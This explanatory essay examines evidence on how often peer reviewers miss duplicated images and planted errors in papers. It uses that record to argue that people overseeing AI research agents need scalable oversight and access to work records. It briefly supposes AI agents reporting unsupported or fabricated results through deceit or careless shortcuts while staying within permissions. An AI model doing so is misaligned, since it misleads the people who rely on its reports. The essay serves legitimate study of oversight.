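# What Peer Review's Failures with Fabricated Figures Imply for Overseeing AI-Generated Research

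## What does peer review check, and why compare it with overseeing AI research?

In peer review, a scientific journal asks outside experts to read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. Scientists, funders and universities treat passing it as the main sign that a claim deserves attention. In documented cases, however, reviewers have approved papers whose images came from no experiment, and other researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and why.

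That record is relevant to overseeing AI research too. AI systems have begun to plan studies, run experiments and write up the results. The people responsible for these systems, much like a journal's reviewers, must judge work they did not see done.

### From submission to publication

Authors send a manuscript to a journal, where an editor reads it first. The editor rejects many submissions at this stage because the topic does not suit the journal or the result looks weak, and sends the rest to reviewers, usually two or three researchers who work on related questions. Most reviewers are unpaid and anonymous, and fit the reading around their own research. Each reports on the paper's strengths and faults. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. If the authors revise it, the reviewers may read the new version too. The journal publishes the version the editor accepts.

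Reviewers normally see the text, figures, summary tables and often a supplementary file with further methods and figures. An expert can use these to judge whether the design could answer the question, whether the statistics suit the design, and whether the conclusion goes further than the results allow. Reviewers normally do not see the raw data, the laboratory notebook, the original camera or microscope files, or the rejected runs. Some journals ask for full datasets or uncropped images, and practice varies a lot between fields. Still, the usual arrangement is output-only review, which means judging research from the finished paper without its work records (the code, logs, raw data and intermediate outputs from the research process).

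Peer review catches faulty reasoning fairly well, because the reasoning is in the paper. It is much worse at detecting experiments that never took place, because reviewers can check little except how the figures look and whether the numbers are consistent.

### Why a photograph in a biology paper is data

Many of the pictures in a biology paper are the measurements themselves, though readers from outside the field may take them for illustrations. The western blot is one of the most common examples.

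A western blot is an image whose bands show which proteins are in a sample. To make one, a researcher breaks open cells, puts the protein mixture from each sample into its own lane at the top of a slab of gel, and runs an electric current through the gel. Small proteins travel farther than large ones, so the current sorts the mixture by size. The researcher then moves the proteins onto a thin membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. A label on the antibody gives off light or colour, so a photograph of the membrane shows a band wherever that protein sits, with darker bands where there is more of it.

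Suppose a paper claims that a drug removes a certain protein from cancer cells. The evidence may be two lanes, with a dark band for untreated cells and a faint one for treated cells. The second band might also be faint because its lane held less material. To check for this, researchers include a loading control, a second row of bands for a protein such as beta-actin, which cells make in fairly steady amounts. If the control bands match but the bands for the protein being studied differ, the drug is a better explanation than uneven loading.

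The whole argument therefore depends on the photographs coming from the samples named in the caption. If an author pastes in a control row from another experiment, the figure looks just as convincing, but the comparison is no longer valid. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) inspected thousands of papers by eye for *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, and reused beta-actin controls were among the most common simple duplications they found. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who now works as a consultant on scientific integrity, told Times Higher Education in *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that the photos in a paper "are proof that the experiment happened." She added that she is very worried about generative AI, because it can produce photographs and datasets that look entirely convincing.

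### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

US federal rules distinguish between fabrication and falsification. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them," as quoted in the University of Tennessee Health Science Center's *Research Misconduct*. An example is presenting a blot of samples that nobody ran. Falsification is manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents what was done, such as by erasing an awkward band from a real blot.

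The same rules do not count honest error as misconduct. A researcher assembling a figure may pick the wrong file and show one control panel twice, and the printed result can be identical to a deliberate reuse. People who study the problem therefore often use a neutral term, inappropriate image duplication, when the same image or part of one is presented as the result of different experiments, whether by mistake or on purpose. Bik and colleagues could not tell from the images whether a duplication was intentional. They thought plain repeats were the most likely to be honest mistakes, and that misconduct was somewhat more likely where someone had shifted, rotated or altered the copy, since that takes conscious effort.

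Intent is even harder to apply when software does the work. The US National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct, as Northern Kentucky University (NKU) quotes it from December 2025, covers fabrication that a person commits through tools, "including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools." That wording fits a scientist who asks a model for a fake blot better than it fits an AI system that invents a result without being asked to. For checking, though, it is more useful to ask whether any experiment produced the data. If none did, a checker can call an AI system's output fabricated without deciding what, if anything, the system intended.

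A paper mill is a business that mass-produces papers, often fabricated, and sells them, or places in their author lists, to researchers who need publications. A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Retractions are rare. Bik and colleagues counted 4,160 among the more than 24 million articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, in May 2016, or 0.017%. They considered this rate a poor measure of how many papers contain errors, because most retractions follow misconduct and many papers that are merely wrong are never retracted.

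### How to score a checker

Three numbers describe how well any checker performs, whether it is a reviewer, software or an AI model. Sensitivity is the share of flawed items that the checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of items under review that are flawed.

The table below uses hypothetical numbers. Of 1,000 papers, 40 are flawed, a base rate of 4%. The checker flags 50% of the flawed papers (its sensitivity) and 5% of the sound ones (its false-positive rate).

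| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sound papers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All papers | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 68 flagged papers are flawed. The checker rarely flags a sound paper, but sound papers are so much more numerous that they make up most of the flagged ones. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would lose 48 sound papers. About 2% of the 932 papers that pass are flawed, which a reader might find tolerable.

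The second result depends heavily on the base rate. If the same checker receives 1,000 papers of which 400 are flawed, it flags 200 of the flawed papers, misses the other 200, and clears 570 of the 600 sound ones. Roughly a quarter of the papers that pass are then flawed (200 of 770), though the checker is no worse than before. Scrutiny that suits mostly honest and careful researchers can therefore fail badly when a larger share of papers is flawed. Paper mills can increase that share, and research by AI systems could too, if those systems turn out to make serious errors more often than people do.

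### What AI research agents do now

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans studies, runs experiments or analyses, and writes up the results with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on computational research, describes systems that attempt the whole process, from choosing a problem to writing the manuscript. In some cases, an automated reviewer then judges the manuscript.

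The leading AI companies already use agents for a substantial part of their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The same report said about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic oversees these agents by screening each action before it takes effect, but an agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still report a wrong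 result.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Better models may not explain the whole rise, since researchers also changed what they delegated. Agent running time had reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. People at the company still "judge which ideas and results to pursue" (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026), and each of them now has far more output to judge.

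Some of that output has already been released with mistakes. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. That was quick, but mathematics is a favourable case because a proof contains its own evidence, and the release included formal versions of many of the proofs. The evidence for an experimental result is in records outside the paper, which a reader may never get.

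Those records are often missing for AI research too. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (logs of what the program did) needed to reproduce a run. Code shows only what a system could have done, so without the trace a reader cannot easily tell whether a reported result was the only attempt or the best of two hundred. The sample is small and consists mostly of AI and machine-learning research, where sharing files is easy, so the findings may not apply to other sciences or inside companies. Still, the sample suggests that this work commonly arrives as a finished manuscript plus some code.

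### The argument to be tested

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. In one method, a second AI system searches the work for errors. Another divides a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

Peer review can support the case that research needs such methods. Experts who read finished papers miss much fabricated work, and AI research will often reach people as finished, plausible papers, so expert reading alone will miss much there too. Expert reading may still be worthwhile, and experts might do far better if they also had the work records. The argument applies even if AI systems are honest, because an unsupported result that looks sound is equally hard for a reader to catch whether it came from deceit, a bug or a careless shortcut.

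The argument could fail in two places. The first is in measuring how many flawed papers reviewers miss. Sensitivity is hard to measure in practice because someone has to know which papers are flawed, and the best-known surveys cover only published papers. Bik and colleagues reported duplicated images in 3.8% of the papers they screened, but that figure does not show how many such papers reviewers stopped. In the table above, about 2% of the passing papers were flawed after a checker had caught half of the flawed ones. A checker that flagged nothing would leave the same 2% if only 21 of the 1,000 papers had been flawed at the start. To tell a fair checker from a useless one, researchers need another design, such as planting known errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers find. However, a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a real fabrication.

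The comparison also depends on how closely overseeing AI research resembles peer review. An AI research agent can log every step it takes, which a human fraudster is unlikely to do, but it may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers have never learned to look for. Because of such differences, peer review's record could make overseeing AI research seem harder or easier than it is.

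## How many duplicated figures do reviewers let through?

Duplicated images are easy to count because both copies are usually in the published paper. A reader can compare two panels with different captions and see that they show the same cells, without asking the laboratory for anything. If such a pair is published, the reviewers and editors either missed it or did not act on it.

### The survey of 20,621 papers

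Bik and colleagues collected 20,621 research papers containing the phrase "Western blot", published between 1995 and 2014 in 40 journals in microbiology, cancer research and general biology. About two-fifths were from one very large journal, PLoS One, in 2013 and 2014. Bik checked the figures by eye on the publishers' websites. She looked at blots, microscope images, photographs of plates, plants and animals, and the dot plots that biologists use to show measurements of individual cells. She skipped bar charts and line graphs.

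When a figure looked suspicious, Bik adjusted its colours in Preview, Apple's image viewer. Her co-authors, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, then examined it independently. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers she had picked out.

They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and sorted each paper by the most serious kind it contained:

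- Simple duplication (230 papers): the same panel appears twice, unchanged, as the result of two experiments. In one paper, a beta-actin control in one corner of a figure was identical to the control in the opposite corner, although the two belonged to different experimental conditions.
- Duplication with repositioning (356 papers): one image is a shifted, rotated or mirrored version of another. In a paper on brain tumour cells, three of four panels overlapped, so photographs presented as different treatments seemed to show the same specimen.
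- Duplication with alteration (196 papers): part of an image, such as a band or a group of cells, recurs inside what should be a different measurement. One blot showed ten protein fractions, and its last two lanes appeared to contain the same band.

None of this took special software. The flaws were visible to someone looking for them, and the journals had published the papers anyway. But Bik may be unusually good at looking. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018), Casadevall credited her with a "remarkable ability" to spot patterns. An average reviewer given the same instructions might miss duplications that she can see.

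The 3.8% is probably an underestimate for papers of this type, though nobody knows how many duplications Bik missed. She compared images only within a paper, so she could not catch an author who reused a blot from an earlier publication. She checked the supplementary figures only when she had already found a problem in the main ones.

The result also depends on what counts as a fault. An earlier study by Oksvold reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals and found duplicates in 6.8%. They attributed much of the gap to images repeated for the same experiment, which Oksvold counted and they did not. A separate software-based survey, *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, found manipulated images in about 6% of papers.

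The problem papers were concentrated among certain researchers. Bik and colleagues took 559 of them, screened 2,425 other papers by the same first and last authors, and found duplications in 269 (11.1%), almost three times the rate in the main survey. They concluded that some researchers prepare figures in a way that keeps producing the problem. An editor who finds one duplicated figure therefore has good reason to check the author's other papers. Longer author lists gave no protection, perhaps because most co-authors never look closely at figures that someone else has assembled. Papers with duplications had about seven authors on average, which was not significantly different from the other papers.

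### The follow-up at Molecular and Cellular Biology

An outside reader can spot a duplication but cannot demand the original files, which a journal can at least request. In *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (2018), Bik, Fang and colleagues screened 960 papers that Molecular and Cellular Biology had published from 2009 to 2016 and found inappropriate duplications in 59 of them (6.1%). The journal asked their authors for the original data, compared these with the printed figures, and then corrected 41 papers, retracted 5 and took no action on 13.

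About 70% of the cases ended in a correction and 8% in a retraction. The study concluded that most duplications were mistakes made while preparing figures. That seems likely, but Bik told Retraction Watch that her team had believed authors who said a duplication was a mistake, so the conclusion partly reflects those authors' own accounts.

Some of the cases that led to no action show how quickly evidence disappears. The preprint version of the study listed 12 such cases. Four had been resolved in correspondence, but two came from laboratories that had closed, and six involved papers older than the journal's six-year limit for investigating. Fang pointed out that the main US funders require researchers to keep records for only three years after their final report.

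Readers had not caught the problems that reviewers missed, either. According to The Scientist's *Journal cleans up image archives*, the journal's first two months of notices covered two retractions and eight corrections. None of those ten papers had drawn a prior complaint on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published work.

This study's headline estimate is less certain than its counts. The researchers calculated that if about a tenth of papers with duplications deserve retraction, some 35,000 biomedical papers are candidates, with a range of about 6,600 to 87,000. They multiplied the 8.8 million publications that PubMed indexed for 2009–2016 by 3.8% and then by roughly a tenth. But the tenth comes from only five retractions, and the 3.8% comes from papers that mention western blots, whereas many of the 8.8 million contain no photographic data.

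Molecular and Cellular Biology also tried screening accepted papers before publication. In two months, its staff checked 83 manuscripts and found image concerns in 12 (14.5%). Resolving a problem before publication took an average of 30 minutes of staff time per affected paper, compared with six hours afterward. The journal had checked figures before, but duplications got through. Fang explained that the earlier procedure looked for obvious splicing, where an author joins pieces of different gels, and "is not designed to detect" the duplications that Bik finds.

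### From published papers to a detection rate

The 3.8% depends on both how often authors submit duplicated figures and how often reviewers stop them, so it does not give a detection rate on its own. A short formula shows how wide a range of detection rates is possible.

Let f be the share of submitted manuscripts with a duplication, and let d be the share of those that review stops. Out of N submissions, fN are flawed. Review stops fdN of them, which leaves f(1 − d)N flawed manuscripts among N(1 − fd) in total. If the journal accepts the remaining flawed and sound manuscripts at the same rate, the flawed share of its published papers, P, is

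P = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd).

Solving for the detection rate gives

d = (f − P) / (f(1 − P)).

With P fixed at 3.8%, the answer swings widely with the unknown f:

| Flawed share of submissions (f) | Share of flawed submissions that review stops (d) |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 84% |

Published papers alone can't show what share of duplicated figures reviewers catch. A critic of peer review could accept Bik's count and say that about 5% of submissions contain duplications and reviewers catch a quarter of them, while a defender could accept the same count and say that the share is closer to 20% and reviewers catch most.

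The formula also simplifies what journals do, because reviewers who notice a duplication may ask for a corrected figure instead of recommending rejection. If the corrected paper then counts as sound, P = f(1 − d). The estimates of d change little, to 24% for f = 5% and 81% for f = 20%.

A more serious difficulty is that manuscripts with careless figures may also contain weak science. If reviewers reject them for other reasons, d will count duplications the reviewers never saw as ones they caught. Authors can also send a rejected manuscript to another journal, so a duplication may go through several sets of reviewers before it is published, and one rejection does not guarantee that it stays out of the literature.

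### What journals find when they screen

The obvious place to look for the missing number, f, is at journals that check images themselves. The Journal of Cell Biology was among the first. It moved to electronic submission in 2002, and its managing editor, Mike Rossner, had to reformat some unusable PowerPoint images from one of the first manuscripts to arrive and noticed that someone had altered them. Tompa's *Finding the false* describes the procedure that followed. For every accepted manuscript, editors adjust the contrast and brightness of each image in Photoshop, which can reveal signs of cutting and pasting that are invisible at normal settings.

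By early 2006 the journal had found that 25% of accepted manuscripts contained at least one figure that broke its guidelines, according to the news report *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006). Most authors resolved the problem by supplying the originals. The journal's editor, Ira Mellman, put fraud at 1%.

*Image Integrity in Research Publication* (Christopher, 2020) compares screening results at several publishers. Figures needed changes in 20% of manuscripts at the Journal of Cell Biology and at EMBO Press, 25% at eLife and 31% at Royal Society Open Biology. Each of the four rejected about 1% of manuscripts because of fabrication, deliberate manipulation or other serious problems. The totals for manuscripts needing changes include excessive contrast, undisclosed splices and mismatched enlargements, so they are not comparable with Bik's 3.8%. In eLife's pilot with 100 manuscripts,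 screeners recorded 18 duplications.

*Figure errors, sloppy science, and fraud* (Williams, Casadevall and Jackson, 2019) describes a check by the Journal of Clinical Investigation of 200 papers that were close to acceptance, most of them already revised after review. The editors found image problems in 55 papers. They judged the problems minor in 49, such as a copy-and-paste error or an image shown twice without saying so, and moderate in 4. The journal rejected the other 2 papers, whose authors could not satisfactorily explain the images. The reviewers had missed "the vast majority" of the issues.

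More recently, publishers have begun using software that flags possible duplicates for a person to confirm. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* (Evanko) reports on nine journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which also published *Molecular and Cellular Biology* at the time of the 2018 study.

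| Journals | Manuscripts screened | What the screen found | Rejected, withdrawn or acceptance revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Clinical Investigation, 2018–19 (Williams and colleagues) | 200 | Image issues in 55 (27.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Nine cancer journals, 2021–22 (Evanko) | 1,367 | Duplications in 195 (14%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| 15 microbiology journals, 2023–24 (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 2,627 | Duplications in 248 (9.4%) | 6 (0.2%) |

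These rates are well above 3.8%, but part of the difference comes from how duplication is defined. At the cancer journals, authors said that in 58 cases they had repeated an image on purpose for presentation. Without those cases, the share falls from 14% to about 10%. The tool also helped five editors find 11 duplications in 27 manuscripts, compared with 5 by eye, so some of the gap between these counts and Bik's may be duplications that a human screener would miss.

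Chaturvedi and colleagues divided their 248 cases by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts and got 3.9%. Because this was close to Bik's 3.8%, they inferred that duplication had not become more common at their journals. But the 6,416 included thousands of manuscripts that staff did not screen with the tool, while every paper in Bik's survey mentioned western blots. The 9.4% among screened manuscripts is the closer comparison, so duplication may have become more common, though that figure includes some images that authors had reused from earlier papers, which Bik did not look for.

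None of these counts gives f, because the Journal of Cell Biology, the Journal of Clinical Investigation, the cancer journals and the microbiology journals all screened only manuscripts that had already passed review. This was sensible, since checking manuscripts that will be rejected wastes staff time. ASM receives nearly 17,500 submissions in an average year and accepts about 6,300, and its pilot covered none of the roughly 11,000 it turned down. ASM has since moved the check to the revision stage, which is earlier but still excludes manuscripts that reviewers rejected outright.

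These journals measured something closer to P, because they checked manuscripts just before publication. The share at submission was presumably at least as high, unless reviewers accept papers with duplicated figures more readily than others. The measurements therefore give a lower limit for f but barely narrow the range of possible values for d. If 10% of manuscripts contain duplications after review, then f = 12% implies that reviewers stopped 19% of the flawed submissions, and f = 30% implies 74%.

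The closest thing to direct evidence on reviewers is a later editorial in the Journal of Clinical Investigation, *Data we can trust* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). In one year, that journal and its sister title, JCI Insight, rejected 22 manuscripts over image problems, and authors withdrew 3 more after questions about duplications. All 25 had otherwise satisfied the reviewers and editors, and a reviewer had identified an image issue in only one of them.

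One in 25, or 4%, understates reviewers' sensitivity, because manuscripts they stopped over a suspicious figure never reached this screen. Still, the cases in the sample were serious enough to sink a paper, and careful reviewers would probably have questioned more of them, even if the authors then explained the problem away. It seems more likely that most reviewers were not checking for duplication at all.

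A journal could properly measure how often reviewers miss duplicated figures by screening a random sample of manuscripts on arrival, keeping the results from the reviewers, and then counting how many of the known duplications their reports mentioned. The ethical drawback is that editors would be sending out papers they already doubted, but they could still stop any problem before publication.

### Why the rate differs between journals

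In Bik's survey, the rate ranged from 0.3% at the Journal of Cell Biology to 12.4% at the International Journal of Oncology. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, reports the counts as 1 paper in 329 and 11 in 89. With such small counts, sampling error could put the second journal's true rate anywhere from about 7% to 21%. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole gap, because at the survey's average rate Bik would have found about 12 problem papers in the Journal of Cell Biology sample rather than one.

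Bik and colleagues took the Journal of Cell Biology's low rate as a sign that its screening works, but the formula also allows other explanations. If reviewers and staff together stop a quarter of flawed manuscripts at both journals, then about 0.4% of submissions to the Journal of Cell Biology and 16% of those to the International Journal of Oncology would have to be flawed, and the whole difference would come from what authors submit. If 16% of submissions are flawed at both, the Journal of Cell Biology must be stopping about 98% of the flawed ones.

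The journal's own records support the case for screening. Its staff found figures that needed attention in 20% to 25% of accepted manuscripts, about the same as at EMBO Press and eLife, so its authors were evidently not submitting spotless figures. But the records don't show how many of those problems were duplications, which weakens the argument. Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies*, the journal's current rules, say that staff check every accepted manuscript for duplicated images and for features that someone has moved, removed or introduced, and that the journal may revoke acceptance if the image processing changes the conclusions.

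There is also good evidence that duplication rates depend on who wrote the paper. Within PLoS One, where every manuscript faced the same journal policies, papers from China and India contained duplications almost twice as often as their share of the sample would predict. Papers from Japan contained them about a quarter as often as expected, and papers from the United Kingdom about half as often. Differences in training, career pressure or type of experiment could all contribute, but the survey did not separate them. These national differences, along with the 11.1% rate among other papers by the same authors, make it unlikely that the quality of checking explains all the variation between journals.

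Journals with higher impact factors, meaning more citations per article, tended to have fewer duplications. The relationship was weak, and either more careful authors or more careful editors could explain it. Bik and colleagues also did not count the panels in each paper, so some journals may have had more duplications because their papers contain more images.

Authors might also avoid journals that screen. Bik and colleagues raised this risk and called for journals to act together. Such avoidance would make screening look more effective than it is, because a strict journal's rate of flawed papers would fall while those papers appeared elsewhere. None of the screening reports tracks where rejected manuscripts went, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably matters more for fraud than for honest mistakes, since authors who don't know a figure contains an error have no reason to avoid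 screening. Most of the authors whom the cancer and microbiology journals contacted seem to have been unaware of their errors, and screening allowed their papers to be corrected before publication.

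## How many planted errors do reviewers find?

In a planted-error trial, researchers insert the errors themselves, so they know how many each reviewer could have found and can measure the detection rate. A reviewer who names three out of nine has a sensitivity of 33% on that manuscript. Counts of published flaws leave this rate unknown and omit rejected manuscripts, whereas a trial can include a paper whether or not a journal would have published it. Researchers also use the method to test AI reviewers, and it could serve as a routine check on human oversight of AI research.

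### The BMJ trial

One of the largest of these trials took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of different ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. They then randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

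On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for the second and third papers. Even these scores may overstate how well the journal's reviewers do as a whole, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

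Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. If each reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, reports an actual standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start, and a biased procedure undermines the whole comparison. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed this error out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study.

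Roughly two-thirds of reviewers still recommended rejecting the first paper, which the researchers considered the right response. One serious flaw can be enough to reject a paper, and each reviewer had nine chances to find one. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error would catch at least one of the nine 95% of the time, but would catch the error in a paper with only one 29% of the time. The rejection rates in this trial are therefore a poor guide to what happens when an otherwise careful paper contains a single invented result.

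### Did the experiment make reviewers look worse than they are?

The BMJ reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them, so they might have made more or less effort than usual. An earlier trial at the same journal, *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998), suggests that this mattered little. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses (25%), and none found more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference either.

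Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, got a similar result at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About 200 reviewers assessed their fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, which contained ten major errors. On average, reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who recommended rejection found 39%.

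Reviewers may also leave errors they noticed out of their reports. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had unknowingly reviewed the BMJ's paper with eight errors. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted, but they never asked. In a trial that counts errors, her report would score three out of eight, though it gave the editors all they needed for a decision.

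Her objection is reasonable, and the true detection rate is probably somewhat higher than 25% to 33%, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall. If reviewers were mainly stopping once they had found enough to condemn the paper, those who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than the rest. In both the BMJ trial and Baxt's study, they listed more. A reviewer who recommended publishing one of the BMJ papers and did not mention its biased randomisation had either missed the flaw or failed to see how serious it was.

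These trials are more than twenty years old, and reviewers may have improved since then. Kevin Boudreau, in a review of randomised experiments on peer review revised in January 2026, still described causal research on the subject as limited.

### What training changed

Training helped a little. On the second BMJ paper, reviewers who used the self-taught package found 3.14 major errors on average, those who attended the workshop found 2.96, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for first-round scores and multiple comparisons. Even the best group missed more than 60% of the major errors.

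Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper: 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, against 76% of the untrained group. Training may have improved their judgment or just made them harsher. The trial could not tell which, because every test paper deserved rejection and so it could not measure how often reviewers would reject sound papers.

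Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, summarises its 2023 review of ten randomised trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* The summary concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. It cites one trial of 418 reviewers in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Those numbers match the third round of the BMJ trial, so they are not a second, independent result.

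Giving reviewers a narrower job may work better than general training. Chauvin et al. (2019) trained early-career researchers to use a tool for checking reports of randomised trials, and found that they were more likely than journals' usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting. But this is easier than spotting a false result, because the checker knows what information the paper should contain.

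### Adding more reviewers

When one reviewer misses an error, another may catch it. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding an error, and they work independently, then the probability that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently finds 28.7% of the errors, the exact rate for the first BMJ paper, two reviewers together would find 49% and three would find 64%.

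These figures are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that three of the nine errors are easy, with a 66% chance that any given reviewer finds them, and the other six are hard, with a 10% chance. A single reviewer still finds 28.7% on average. But a second reviewer will mostly find the same easy errors again, and adds less:

| Number of reviewers | Share found if all errors are equally hard | Share found if three are easy and six are hard |
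|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 64% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |

For two reviewers, the loss equals the variance of p across the errors, which is 0.07 in this hypothetical case, so a second reviewer adds less when p varies more from error to error. If an error has left no trace in the paper, p is zero and no number of reviewers will find it.

Real errors vary in difficulty. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to look for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true, in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The paper contained 39, none of them planted. 82% of the readers missed even the most noticeable one, and nobody noticed that the numbers implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure scale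 that has no negative values.

Overall, the readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Half the readers were medical students, so experienced reviewers would probably do better. But even the published researchers who spent at least the median time of 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5%.

Extra readers can still help a lot when they are motivated. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports for discrepancies, and a senior colleague then joined them to check the results. Of the 479 discrepancies on the final list, 299 (62%) had been spotted by only one of the three scientists and 69 (14%) by all three. On average each scientist found 46% of the list, and together they found 93%. These last two percentages are too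 high, since the list leaves out anything that all four people missed. But the small overlap suggests that a journal relying on one careful reader would miss many errors that a second or third could find.

### From flaws of method to invented data

The BMJ trial tested whether reviewers could spot methodological flaws in the text. A reviewer who reads that a trial used a biased randomisation procedure can object from the text alone. A paper with fabricated data may contain no such flaw, because someone who invents 200 patients can describe a flawless randomisation procedure and a sensible sample size just as easily as flawed ones. Baxt's migraine trial was itself invented, but the researchers scored reviewers on whether they found the errors in it, not on whether they realised the trial had never taken place.

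For this reason, the 25% to 33% found in the BMJ trials is more likely to overstate than understate how often reviewers catch competent fabrication. After Science retracted two stem-cell papers over fraud in 2006, its editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, said that peer review cannot detect fraud "if it is artfully done" (quoted in *Reply to discussion of “Editorial—The peer-review system”*, 2006).

Much fabrication is careless, however, and invented numbers often contradict each other. The three scientists searched 100 reports for discrepancies without knowing which half came from papers that journals had later retracted. They found discrepancies in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to ask for the raw data, but weak evidence of fraud on its own. Finding none is not very reassuring either, because 4 of the 23 reports retracted for misconduct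 contained no discrepancy that any of the scientists could find.

Fabricators can also choose their results, and reviewers seem to read positive results less critically. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the identical methods higher scores in the positive version. An author who makes up a positive finding may therefore be reviewed less critically than an honest author who reports that a treatment had no effect.

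### Improvement and deterrence

Catching errors is only part of peer review's purpose. Reviewers also ask for missing details, suggest better analyses and persuade authors to tone down their claims. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled two small randomised trials at the same journal, which tested adding a statistician to the usual reviewers. The final manuscripts of papers reviewed with a statistician scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than those of papers reviewed without one, a moderate improvement. The rating scale measured how fully and clearly a paper described the research, which helps readers judge a real study but does not show whether the study happened.

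Peer review may also deter fraud. A researcher who expects experts to read a paper closely may decide against inventing its data. Planted-error trials can't measure this effect because they only test how reviewers handle papers that have been written. Its size is unknown and depends on how likely researchers think they are to be caught. Those who know how rarely reviewers ask for raw data have less to fear. Review probably discourages crude fabrication, which an expert might recognise, more than fabrication by someone who knows the field well enough to invent plausible results.

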